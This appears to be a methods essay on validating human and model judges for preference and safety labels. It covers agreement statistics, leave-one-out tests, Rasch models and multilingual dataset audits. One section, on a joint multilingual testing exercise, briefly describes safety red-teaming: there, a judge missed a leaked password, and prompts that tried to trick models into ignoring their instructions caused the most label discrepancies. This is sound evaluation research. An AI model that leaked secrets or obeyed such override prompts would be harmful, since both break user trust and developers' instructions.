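In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset almost entirely with language models, which wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. To check the judging, three doctoral students, all native speakers, labelled 300 pairs of answers that six models had also judged. The averages below come from the published agreement rates for each pair of judges.

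| Who was compared | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 78.4% | 76.7–80.0% |
| Students with models | 82.9% | 74.3–90.3% |
| Models with each other | 92.7% | 89.6–96.0% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The middle row gives this some support, since two of the three students agreed with every model more often than with either of the other students. The last row is much weaker evidence, because models can agree by making the same mistakes.

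A rough calculation suggests that they do. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and everyone errs independently at a fixed rate. The first two rows then imply that the students were right about 88% of the time and the models about 94%. Two such models would agree on 88% of pairs, not 92.7%. If two judges are each right with probability a and agree with probability P, the share of one judge's errors that the other repeats is

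$$1 - \frac{1-P}{2(1-a)}$$

For these models that share is about 43%, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. The calculation ignores the students' option to call a tie. It also can't rule out an explanation more favourable to the models, that they share knowledge the students lack. The prompts covered 724 university subjects, but all three students worked in computer science. Only experts in those subjects could tell which explanation is right.

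The same formula shows why a panel of models can be a poor substitute for a panel of people. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and agree on 90% of pairs, each repeats three-quarters of the other's errors, so a third judge like them would add little to a vote.

Models are likely to share errors because they train on much of the same text, and some train on other models' output. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most of the answers fell into two groups, one about time as a river and a smaller one about time as a weaver. They could not establish the cause, but they warn that combining several models may not bring real diversity. Their result concerns writing, and models that write similar answers may still differ when they judge answers.

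Haznitrama and Oh tested judging more directly by reversing the wording of checklist questions, so that the correct answer switched between "yes" and "no" while the content stayed the same. Accuracy fell for all three judges, by 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24 for GPT-5.4 and 58 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Judges from three companies therefore had the same weakness, which could have been mistaken for agreement on questions worded in the usual direction.

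A project should report agreement among people separately from any figure that includes models. If Jin and colleagues had pooled all nine judges, average agreement would have been 86.6%, eight percentage points higher than agreement among the students alone.

### A leave-one-out test

A model that matches reviewers 68% of the time may be as good as another person if the reviewers match each other 70% of the time, but not if they match each other 90% of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 items, and for labels such as preferences it works as follows:

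1. Leave out one reviewer.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining reviewers who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the omitted person.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's. Call this rate $\rho_f$. Then count how often the person's share is at least as high as the model's, and call this $\rho_h$.
4. Test whether $\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper than a person.
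5. Repeat for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose reviewers A, B and C judge 100 pairs without ties, and the analyst leaves out C. A and B agree on 70 pairs. Both C and the model match them on 45 of those, only the model does on 11, only C does on 5, and neither does on 9. A and B disagree on the other 30 pairs, so C and the model each match exactly one of them and do equally well. The model therefore does at least as well as C on 95 pairs, which makes $\rho_f$ 95%, and C does at least as well as the model on 89, which makes $\rho_h$ 89%.

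The model wins clearly with an allowance (ε) of 0.1 (p < 0.001), but its six-point lead is not significant without one (p ≈ 0.07). The project should therefore choose ε before anyone sees the results.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This shows that replacement is often possible, but a project that tries many combinations and keeps the best should confirm the result on new items.

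Testing each person separately also requires many labels per person, which crowdwork rarely provides. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of the test that does not use reviewers' identities. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, replaces one of them with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if there is strong evidence that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%. If alpha among people is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha with the model has to stay above 0.34.

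Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is probably a little optimistic, because trying five kinds of prompt gives a model five chances to pass. Success depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one dataset is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

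### When people legitimately differ

A model can do well on both tests by matching what most reviewers think. Suppose seven of ten reviewers always prefer the brisker answer, three always prefer the more detailed one, and a model always picks the brisker. If the analyst leaves out one of the seven, the model matches the remaining reviewers exactly as well as that person does, which counts as a win with any allowance above zero. If the analyst leaves out one of the three instead, the model wins on every pair. The model therefore beats all ten reviewers, even though it never picks the answer that three of them prefer.

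In the example with reviewers A, B and C, the 30 pairs on which A and B split are draws whatever the model chooses, so the comparison gives no evidence of whether the model chose sensibly on them. This matters because those are the pairs on which an added vote would decide the result.

Calderon and colleagues propose a modification that respects minority opinions in subjective tasks. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group of reviewers, which suits a project that wants to validate a judge language by language. This requires at least three human labels per item within each group. The project must also know the groups, but a preference for brisk answers, for example, may not correspond to any attribute it recorded.

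Omar and colleagues also advise against using their test when agreement among people is below 0.2, because the model would then have little shared judgement to preserve. Preference data can come close to that limit. MultiPref, one of the two datasets Zhang and colleagues coded by cause of disagreement, had a weighted kappa of 0.268.

Jiang and colleagues tested how closely models' scores match people's when people disagree. They collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, and 25 ratings of each of 750 single answers. They then compared people's average scores with those from four model judges, six reward models and 56 ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, the score was the probability each model assigned to the answer. The models' scores correlated substantially less with people's on items where people disagreed and on items that people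 considered similar in quality.

Part of this drop may come from how the researchers selected the items. When people's average scores all lie close together, correlations fall even if a judge is as accurate as before. To check for this, the researchers could split the 25 people at random and correlate the two halves' averages on the same items. If that correlation fell as much as the judges' did, the drop would not show that the judges were less accurate on these items. Even so, a project should not assume that a judge performs as well on disputed pairs as it does overall.

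### Judges in different languages

Haznitrama and Oh compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with those of native speakers in four languages. The model and the speakers answered yes-or-no questions about a translated line of dialogue rather than stating preferences.

| Language | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 88.5% | Not reported |
| Bengali | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Indonesian | 69.6% | 70.0% |
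| Korean | 75.7% | 77.2% |

In Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, as GPT-4 did overall in the study of ten Indian languages. This is a weaker case for replacing a reviewer than it looks, because only Korean, of these three languages, has a kappa among people (0.280) above the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend. The Indonesian reviewers agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so the judge needed little more than chance agreement to match them.

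The judge also scored more strictly than the reviewers. Haznitrama and Oh estimate that people would have raised the scores by 12 to 19 points in these three languages, but by only 2 in Arabic. The stricter scores may be right, since the judge had access to the original line and the reviewers did not.

The type of question affected the judge's agreement with reviewers differently in Bengali and Korean. Agreement with Bengali reviewers fell from 84% on questions about meaning to about 70% on questions about cultural and social fit, while agreement with Korean reviewers rose from 73% to 79%. A project therefore cannot validate a judge in one language and assume that it has the same strengths in another.

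Reviewers' doubts helped identify which verdicts needed checking. In Korean, the judge matched 77% of the answers that reviewers were sure of and 63% of the rest. Bengali and Indonesian showed the same pattern, but Arabic did not.

### The joint testing exercise

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a larger comparison by national AI institutes and government offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea. They prompted two models in ten languages, using many prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. A third model and human annotators labelled whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The labellers did not compare pairs of responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

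| Language | Judge's label differed from the human one |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common reason was that the judge accepted a harmful response because it opened with a warning. The judge also made plainer mistakes. In one case, a French prompt told a model to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge recorded the secret as safe, even though the reply contained the password.

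Other disagreements concerned the form of refusals. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the response, but the models often gave an explanation before declining. Vij and colleagues note that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite. Those are four of the six languages with discrepancies above 5%, so part of the pattern may be due to the judge applying English norms for how to refuse.

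The Japanese team published enough detail to assess the judge as a flagging tool. The judge rejected 52 of 800 responses to one set of prompts, and the annotators agreed with every rejection. But the annotators also rejected 59 responses that the judge had accepted, so it missed more than half of the unacceptable ones. The judge and the annotators both accepted another 159 responses that only the annotators called refusals. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them reluctant to overrule a rejection.

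These rates do not reliably show which languages suit model judges, because the reviewers and prompts differed between languages. Farsi had a single evaluator, while Korean had four reviewers who often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds, occasionally after reading the judge's output. Prompts that tried to trick a model into ignoring its instructions produced the most discrepancies in every non-English language where they were used, but the Cantonese and Farsi teams did not use them. The low Cantonese rate may therefore be due largely to the choice of prompts rather than the language.

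### How often researchers check their judges

Few projects do even this much checking in every language they cover. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges on multilingual or low-resource material. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two tested only its consistency, and eight did not check it directly. Fifteen relied on a single family of models.

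Even the 23 papers can be less reassuring than they seem. One built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Yorùbá and Telugu, and treated its preferences as the correct answers.

The results collected in the survey suggest that this is risky. Fu and Liu (2025) tested how consistent judges were across 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3, with the worst results in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably helped. An earlier study found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. This is the opposite of Gemini's strictness in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, so a project can't assume which way a judge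 is biased when correcting for it.

Most projects can afford a direct check. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their test, which comes to 300 judgements per language with three human labels on each item. If a model judge will vote on disputed pairs, the check also needs expert labels on a sample of those pairs.

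## Telling a faulty rubric from an unreliable reviewer

Two datasets can have the same overall agreement for different reasons. In both of the following examples, five reviewers choose between two answers on every item, and two reviewers agree on 70% of items on average. In Dataset 1, the agreement between each pair of reviewers is:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 82% | 82% | 52% |
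| B | | 82% | 82% | 52% |
| C | | | 82% | 52% |
| D | | | | 52% |

Four of the ten pairings include E, so the average is (6 × 82 + 4 × 52) / 10 = 70%. In Dataset 2, every cell of this table would be 70%. Its problem appears only when an analyst sorts the items by the criterion that decides them:

| Items | Share of items | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by formality | 40% | 70% | 52% |
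| Decided by another criterion | 60% | 70% | 82% |

Retraining E might help in Dataset 1 but would do little in Dataset 2, where everyone has trouble with formality. Someone other than the reviewers should sort the items by criterion, ideally before any labelling, because reviewers who disagree about a pair may also name different criteria.

A faulty rubric can also look like a reviewer problem. Suppose the rubric requires a "formal" answer, and A, B and C take this to mean polite while D and E take it to mean official-sounding. On the formality items, reviewers with the same reading agree 82% of the time and reviewers with different readings agree 32% of the time. Overall agreement is still 70%, and agreement on formality items is still 52%. But across all items, the table of reviewers now shows 82% agreement for pairs within the same group and 62% for pairs from different groups. A project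 that removed D and E would report 82% agreement but leave the ambiguous word in the rubric. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree, which is one way to find such groups in a larger team.

### From a low figure to its cause

A project can work through the possible causes in this order, starting with the checks that need no new labels:

1. Break agreement down by reviewer, criterion, language and task, and then by combinations of them.
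2. Look at the direction of the disagreements.
3. Compare agreement with each reviewer's self-consistency on repeated pairs.
4. Code the reasons that reviewers gave.
5. Have people label a targeted sample again, with one thing changed.

The breakdown for Dataset 1 shows that E disagrees with the others, but not why. E may be guessing, or E may judge like the others on 53% of items and choose the opposite answer on the remaining 47%, for example because E prefers short answers and the others prefer long ones. In the second case, E would match a colleague on 82% of the ordinary items and 18% of the reversed ones, which also gives 52% overall.

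The direction of a reviewer's disagreements can distinguish guessing from a consistent preference, but only when compared with a baseline. Suppose the majority chose the longer answer on 80 of 100 pairs, and reviewer E disagreed with the majority on 48 pairs, choosing the shorter answer on 40 of them. A guesser who disagreed 48 times would also have chosen the shorter answer on about 38 of those pairs, so E's 40 is little evidence of a preference for short answers. E's choices over all 100 pairs are more informative, because a guesser picks the shorter answer about half the time, while someone who prefers short answers picks it much more often.

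Repeated pairs can also distinguish guessing from a firm preference. In Dataset 2, if reviewers answered repeated formality items consistently, that would suggest that each has a stable reading but the readings differ, though with only two readings, the reviewer table should then show groups of reviewers who agree with each other.

To code reviewers' reasons, a project can adapt the ten causes from *Diverging Preferences* or the adjudicators' reason codes. The coders should not know which reviewer wrote a reason or which explanation the project suspects. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) took this precaution when examining whether benchmark questions favour particular families of language models. Its annotators saw each question's text and a random identifier, but not which family the question favoured.

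The last step needs a control group, because agreement on disputed pairs tends to rise when they are labelled again, even if the rubric stays the same. If two reviewers each independently choose A 70% of the time, they agree 58% of the time. Agreement on the pairs they disputed starts at 0%, and a second round of labels will bring it back to about 58%. For Dataset 2, the project should therefore randomly give half of a new group of reviewers the old wording and half a clearer definition of formality. Both halves should judge formality items and other items. If the definition was the problem, agreement will be higher under the new wording, mainly on the formality items.

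### Removing a reviewer

Dropping reviewer E would raise agreement in Dataset 1 from 70% to 82%. Low agreement is therefore a poor reason to drop a reviewer if the project will report agreement, because the removal itself raises the reported figure. Better reasons are inconsistent answers on repeated pairs, or errors on pairs with a clear correct answer.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compared two metrics using 933 reviews from 46 subject specialists. As a useful safeguard, a team separate from the authors managed the specialists and could exclude someone only on grounds that involved neither metric. The team excluded one further person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Low agreement with other annotators was one of the permitted grounds. This is reasonable when the result concerns the metrics, but it would be circular if the result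 concerned agreement.

A project also can't easily avoid inconsistent reviewers at recruitment. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. Their measure counts some legitimate variation as inconsistency, which weakens the finding, but the finding still gives no support for screening people by background.

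### A statistical model of agreement

With ten languages, six criteria and forty reviewers, separate tables become hard to read, and one cause can appear in several of them. A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the contributions together. Let $y_{irs}$ be 1 if reviewers r and s gave item i the same label and 0 otherwise. For an item in language ℓ decided by criterion c,

$$\log\frac{P(y_{irs}=1)}{P(y_{irs}=0)} = \mu + \lambda_\ell + \gamma_c + w_{\ell c} + u_r + u_s + v_i$$

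Here μ is a baseline, and λ and γ are the effects of language and criterion. The reviewer term u is low for reviewers who agree less with everyone, and the item term v is low for pairs that reviewers disagree on, such as those with closely matched candidates. The term w is the effect of a particular combination of language and criterion. For example, it would be low for formality in Korean if agreement were normal in Korean overall and on formality overall, but poor on formality in Korean, perhaps because that part of the rubric was badly translated.

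The model treats u, v and w as random effects, meaning draws from normal distributions whose spread is estimated from the data. If we ignore variation between items, E's term in Dataset 1 is about 1.44 lower than each colleague's, which is the difference in log-odds between 82% and 52%. In Dataset 2, the reviewer terms are equal, and γ is 1.44 lower for formality than for the other criteria.

The ten pairings on an item are not independent, because if reviewers A and B both match C, they must match each other, so resampling whole prompts gives safer confidence intervals than the model's own. The model can separate the effect of language from that of the reviewers only if the project has anchor items or some reviewers who judge in more than one language. Otherwise, a low Odia term could come from two careless Odia reviewers.

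#### Small slices

Random effects lead to partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each combination towards what the rest of the data predict, most strongly when the combination has few items. A simplified version on the percentage scale gives a cell's own data the weight

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

where τ is the true spread between cells, σ is the spread of single observations and n is the number of items. Suppose average agreement is 70%, true agreement varies between cells with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a cell's observed agreement is 50%. With one pair of reviewers per item, σ is about 46 points. If the cell has 20 items, its weight is 0.19 and the pooled estimate is 66%. If it has 400 items, the weight is 0.83 and the estimate is 53%.

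The pooled estimate of 66% is usually a better guess than the raw 50%, because a rate from only 20 items can easily be off by chance. But pooling can also hide a real fault in a language with few items, because a badly translated rubric that affects only 20 items will look nearly normal. The project should treat such an estimate as a reason to collect more labels in that cell, and publish the raw rate and the number of items beside it.

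#### Many cells

Ten languages and six criteria make 60 cells. Even if nothing were wrong in any of them, independent tests at the 5% level would produce three false positives on average. The chance of at least one is about 95%, so an analyst who keeps searching for a significant result will nearly always find one.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells it flags. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/60, and flags that cell and all those before it. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* used this correction and also required a difference to be at least 0.08, point the same way for both annotators, and point that way in at least three of five benchmarks. A preference project could similarly ignore gaps under five points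 and require a flagged cell to stay low in a second batch. It is better still to test only a few cells, chosen in advance.

### Whether groups read a criterion the same way

Psychologists say that a questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works in the same way for every group. For a rubric, this means that two reviewers who see the same quality in an answer should be equally likely to give it each label, whichever language or team they belong to. Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance on one question, or here one criterion. It differs from general strictness, as in this example of two groups who judge the same answers:

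| Criterion | Group X says "met" | Group Y says "met" | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 70% | 0.54 |
| Complete | 70% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Clear | 75% | 64% | 0.52 |
| Suitably formal | 70% | 30% | 1.69 |

Group Y is stricter by about 0.5 on everything. The groups differ by nearly 1.2 more on formality, which general strictness does not explain. The two groups' rubrics may use words for "formal" that differ in meaning.

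Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set out a model that separates these effects, the many-facet Rasch model. They applied it to a corpus of social media comments that people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. If $p_k$ is the probability that a rater gives response k instead of another on the scale, then

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

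The score θ describes how hateful comment n is, δ how hard it is to say "yes" to question i, α how severe rater j is, and τ how hard it is to move up to response k. Group Y's general strictness would appear in α, but its extra strictness about formality would need a term for that combination of group and criterion. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) instead fitted a separate Rasch model to comments about each of eight social groups. Each participant got eight scores, which the study interprets as tendencies to find hate speech rather than ability, because it assumes no correct answers.

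Most researchers extend a model when it fits badly. Researchers in the Rasch tradition instead treat the bad fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept. This approach suits diagnosing a rubric, because an extra term might improve the model's fit without fixing the rubric. It is less suitable for predicting labels, so a project can use a different model for each purpose.

The model can also reveal faults that agreement does not show. The τ values should rise along a scale, since "strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree". When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate comments, the values for the question about violence followed no consistent order, although alpha among the models was 0.758. The corpus's creators had already reduced the question about genocide from five response options to two because the original thresholds had not worked well for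 human raters either.

Preference labels need a slightly different test. A strict reviewer marks down both candidates, so severity cancels out when the reviewer compares them. A difference in reading matters only if it changes which candidate looks better. For anchor items that both groups judge, an analyst can model the probability that a reviewer in group g chooses candidate A on pair i:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = d_i + \beta_g x_i$$

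The term $d_i$ is the part of the pair's quality gap that both groups share, and $x_i$ is how much more formal A is than B, as rated by someone outside both groups. If β is higher for group Y, Y is more likely than X to choose the more formal answer. For example, on otherwise equal pairs, X might choose the more formal answer 40% of the time and Y 70%, a difference of 1.25 in log-odds.

The test does not show why the groups differ. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), response patterns to questions about hate speech differed by age and personality. These patterns do not directly reveal how beliefs about hate speech differ, a limitation acknowledged in the study. The study tested strict invariance, which also requires equal error in each group, so a failure can simply mean that one group answers less consistently.

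### When a minority reading is a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the rubric if people read a word such as "helpful" differently, and considering personalised models if people's values differ. But both cases can produce the same labels, no matter how often reviewers repeat the labelling.

Suppose three reviewers out of ten consistently choose the more formal answer to messages from customers. They may have misunderstood the rubric, or they may just as easily have understood its requirement for "a suitable tone" and believe, from experience, that customers find informality rude. Their consistency suggests that they aren't careless, and being outnumbered isn't evidence that they are wrong when the task is to judge what people want.

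*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that a minority's labels can carry information that a general pool's labels lack. Raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ labelled comments differently from control groups in several cases. Models trained on labels from these specialised pools could outperform models trained on larger datasets from randomly assigned annotators. The study concerned toxic comments, where personal experience of abuse plausibly matters, so its findings probably do not apply to tasks such as spreadsheet formulas.

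To tell a misreading from a preference, a project can first ask reviewers to define the criterion in their own words, then clarify it and have them judge the pairs again. A single new label is hard to interpret, because a reviewer may follow the clarified rule and still dislike the answer it favours. Two questions avoid this:

- Which answer is more formal, according to this definition?
- Which answer would you rather receive?

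If agreement on the definition rises to 82% but agreement on the preference stays at 52%, the rubric is now clear and people still want different things. Editing the rubric further won't remove that disagreement, but the developers can decide what their model should do or let users choose.

### What changed between MENLO's pilot and its final dataset

The MENLO dataset covers 47 language varieties and is one of the few multilingual preference datasets with published figures for reviewer agreement before and after a revision of the guidelines. Its reviewers rated pairs of answers from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, localised tone or localised factuality. A typical prompt for localised tone is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering in the reviewer's country.

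Whitehouse and colleagues first ran a pilot in five languages they spoke themselves, and struggled to agree even with each other. They then revised the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built a new annotation tool. The figures below show the share of pairs of ratings for localised tone that differed by no more than one point.

| Language | Pilot | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 75% | 84% |
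| German | 74% | 92% |
| Hindi | 74% | 92% |
| Italian | 79% | 71% |
| Russian | 71% | 79% |
| Average | 75% | 84% |

Average agreement rose by nine points, but agreement in Italian fell by eight. The pilot had 40 localised-tone prompts per language and the final dataset about 39. If agreement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, each language's change would have a margin of error of about 13 points and the average change about six. The average rise is therefore probably real, as are the rises in German and Hindi, while the changes in the other three languages could be noise. Italian also had the highest agreement in the pilot, and the highest of several noisy figures tends to fall when measured again.

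Agreement within one point is a lenient measure. Suppose 40% of ratings are 5, 30% are 4, 15% are 3, 10% are 2 and 5% are 1, which roughly matches the mean and spread of the final localised-tone ratings. Two ratings drawn at random from this distribution would be within one point of each other about two-thirds of the time. If ratings were more evenly spread in the pilot, chance agreement was lower then, and part of the rise in agreement did not come from clearer judgement.

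The measure also misses confusion between neighbouring scores. Under the formality rubric, an answer earns 4 for "good use of formal or informal language" and 5 for "excellent use". Reviewers who cannot tell these apart still count as agreeing. Reviewers who prefer opposite answers can also count as agreeing, as in the earlier example of ratings.

The paper's alpha values are hard to reconcile with these percentages. Across all 47 varieties, 82% of localised-tone ratings were within a point of each other, and alpha was 0.83. But if 18% of pairs of ratings differ by at least two points, alpha based on squared differences could be at most about 0.74, given the published standard deviation of 1.17. The percentage and alpha may come from different versions of the labels, or alpha may use a distance other than squared difference. Italian has the lowest agreement on both measures among the five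 languages in the final dataset.

#### Why the rubric cannot take all the credit

Whitehouse and colleagues reasonably credit the revisions as a whole. But the new guidelines came with new prompts and a new tool. The final dataset also had different reviewers, screened with tests, and one or two trained experts per language who gave them feedback. Any of these changes could have raised agreement. The scope of the pilot is also unclear, because the text describes it as covering only localised tone, but a table lists pilot results for all four qualities.

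Between the pilot and final figures, agreement rose by six or seven points for fluency, tone and localised tone, and stayed at 78% for localised factuality. Because the pilot figures are averages over five languages and the final figures cover 47, comparing the qualities does not settle whether the rubric or the reviewers were at fault.

An experiment could separate the guidelines from the prompts. In each of the five languages, the project would recruit people who had seen neither version of the guidelines and randomly assign them to the old or the revised one. All of them would use the same tool, pass the same screening test and judge answers to both the pilot prompts and the revised prompts. Suppose average agreement was:

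| | Pilot prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old guidelines | 75% | 81% |
| Revised guidelines | 78% | 84% |

The total rise is nine points, as in MENLO, but six come from the prompts and three from the guidelines. The project could test the tool or the screening in the same way.

Each version of the guidelines needs perhaps ten reviewers per language, because with only three, one unusual reviewer could produce the whole difference. The project should also plant some formality errors in the answers to check that any rise in agreement comes with better judgement.

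### The audit of Hausa, Swahili and French data

Many multilingual datasets do not publish enough information to start telling a faulty rubric from an unreliable reviewer. Onuoha and colleagues audited 25 portions of safety datasets, each in Hausa, Swahili or French. Only six have a published agreement figure for the human labels on that language's data: two of seven in Hausa, three of ten in Swahili and one of eight in French. The count excludes figures for a whole multilingual collection and figures that compare a model judge with people. At least one dataset's creators had a good reason for omitting agreement, since a second set of labels would have exposed more people to abusive text.

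All six figures concern categories for single texts, not preferences. Two come from Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, who had native speakers of 15 African languages label tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. Another comes from Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, whose XTREMESPEECH dataset sorts extreme posts from four countries into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous. The remaining three are for the AfriSenti and PolyGuard datasets and a collection of Swahili political tweets. The audit gives them as follows:

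| Slice | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AfriHate, Hausa | Free-marginal kappa | 0.75 |
| AfriSenti, Hausa | Free-marginal kappa | 0.66 |
| AfriHate, Swahili | Free-marginal kappa | 0.55 |
| Political tweets, Swahili | Kappa | 0.435, later 0.552 |
| PolyGuard, French | Krippendorff's alpha | about 0.47 |
| XTREMESPEECH, Kenya | Cohen's kappa | 0.13 |

Onuoha and colleagues attribute low agreement on whether a post is derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous to the categories rather than the annotators. They argue that if trained local people can't agree on these labels, the boundaries between them probably don't match a distinction the community makes. They add that agreement is highest where the language community designed the categories for itself.

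#### The coefficients are not comparable

Free-marginal kappa uses the same chance correction as Bennett's S, so chance agreement with three categories is one-third. Under Cohen's kappa, chance agreement for Kenya is about 52%. Converting XTREMESPEECH's raw agreement to the scale that AfriHate uses changes the results considerably:

| XTREMESPEECH slice | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal kappa |
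|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 85.9% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Germany | 68.2% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Kenya | 58.1% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| India | 39.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Using the same coefficient for both shrinks the gap between Kenya and AfriHate's Swahili slice from 0.42 to 0.18. Brazil moves from the lowest agreement of the four countries to the highest, because most of its posts are derogatory and free-marginal kappa does not adjust for that. Neither coefficient suits every purpose, but a ranking that mixes them has little meaning.

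#### The same categories give very different agreement

AfriHate uses the same three categories and the same agreement coefficient for every language, yet its values range from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. If the categories alone were at fault, agreement should be low in every language.

Muhammad and colleagues suggest that the choice of tweets explains some of the high values. For eight of the languages, annotators first picked out tweets that were likely to be hateful or abusive. Average kappa is 0.73 for these languages and 0.58 for the other seven. But seven of the eight had only three annotators, while each of the other languages had between four and 11. Small teams may develop a shared interpretation, so these figures cannot show how much of the difference in agreement comes from the tweets and how much from the annotators.

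XTREMESPEECH's annotators also had a harder task, because the dataset contains no neutral posts. They had to judge how extreme each post was, whereas AfriHate's annotators could easily agree on harmless tweets. The Kenyan posts are poor evidence about Swahili in particular, since only about 8% are purely in Swahili and the rest are in English or a mixture.

Who designed the categories is also a weak explanation for low agreement. XTREMESPEECH's annotators were local fact-checkers who helped design its annotation scheme, and their agreement was still low.

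#### Evidence for a fault in the categories

Still, there is direct evidence from Kenya of a problem with the categories. When Maronikolakis and colleagues discussed inconsistent labels with the annotators, they found that two disagreed about the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, large ethnic groups then in power. One annotator classed them as ethnic minorities because political disputes often set them against everyone else. The other did not, because they are populous and well represented in government. The list of targets had no suitable label for these groups.

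The team added the label "large ethnic group" and had the annotators revisit every passage labelled as targeting an ethnic minority or an indigenous group, including those they had agreed on. Including the agreed passages was right, because two people can choose the same wrong label when the correct one is missing. The new label eventually applied to 2,273 Kenyan passages, more than any other target group label there.

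That dispute was about whom a post targeted, but it may also have affected judgements of extremity, because the definition of exclusionary speech refers to vulnerable groups. Agreement on exclusionary posts was 11.8% in Kenya and 61.6% in Germany. The category seems to have worked in Germany but not in Kenya, the kind of interaction the language-by-criterion term is meant to detect.

Kenya had only two annotators, however, so we can't tell whether the problem is the category or one person who hardly ever used it. Having two more people label a few hundred of the same posts would help. If every pair disagreed about exclusionary speech, the audit's explanation would look much stronger, but if three people agreed and one did not, it would look wrong. For AfriHate, researchers could start without new labels, because *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that 14 of the dataset's languages have individual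 labels with anonymous annotator codes.
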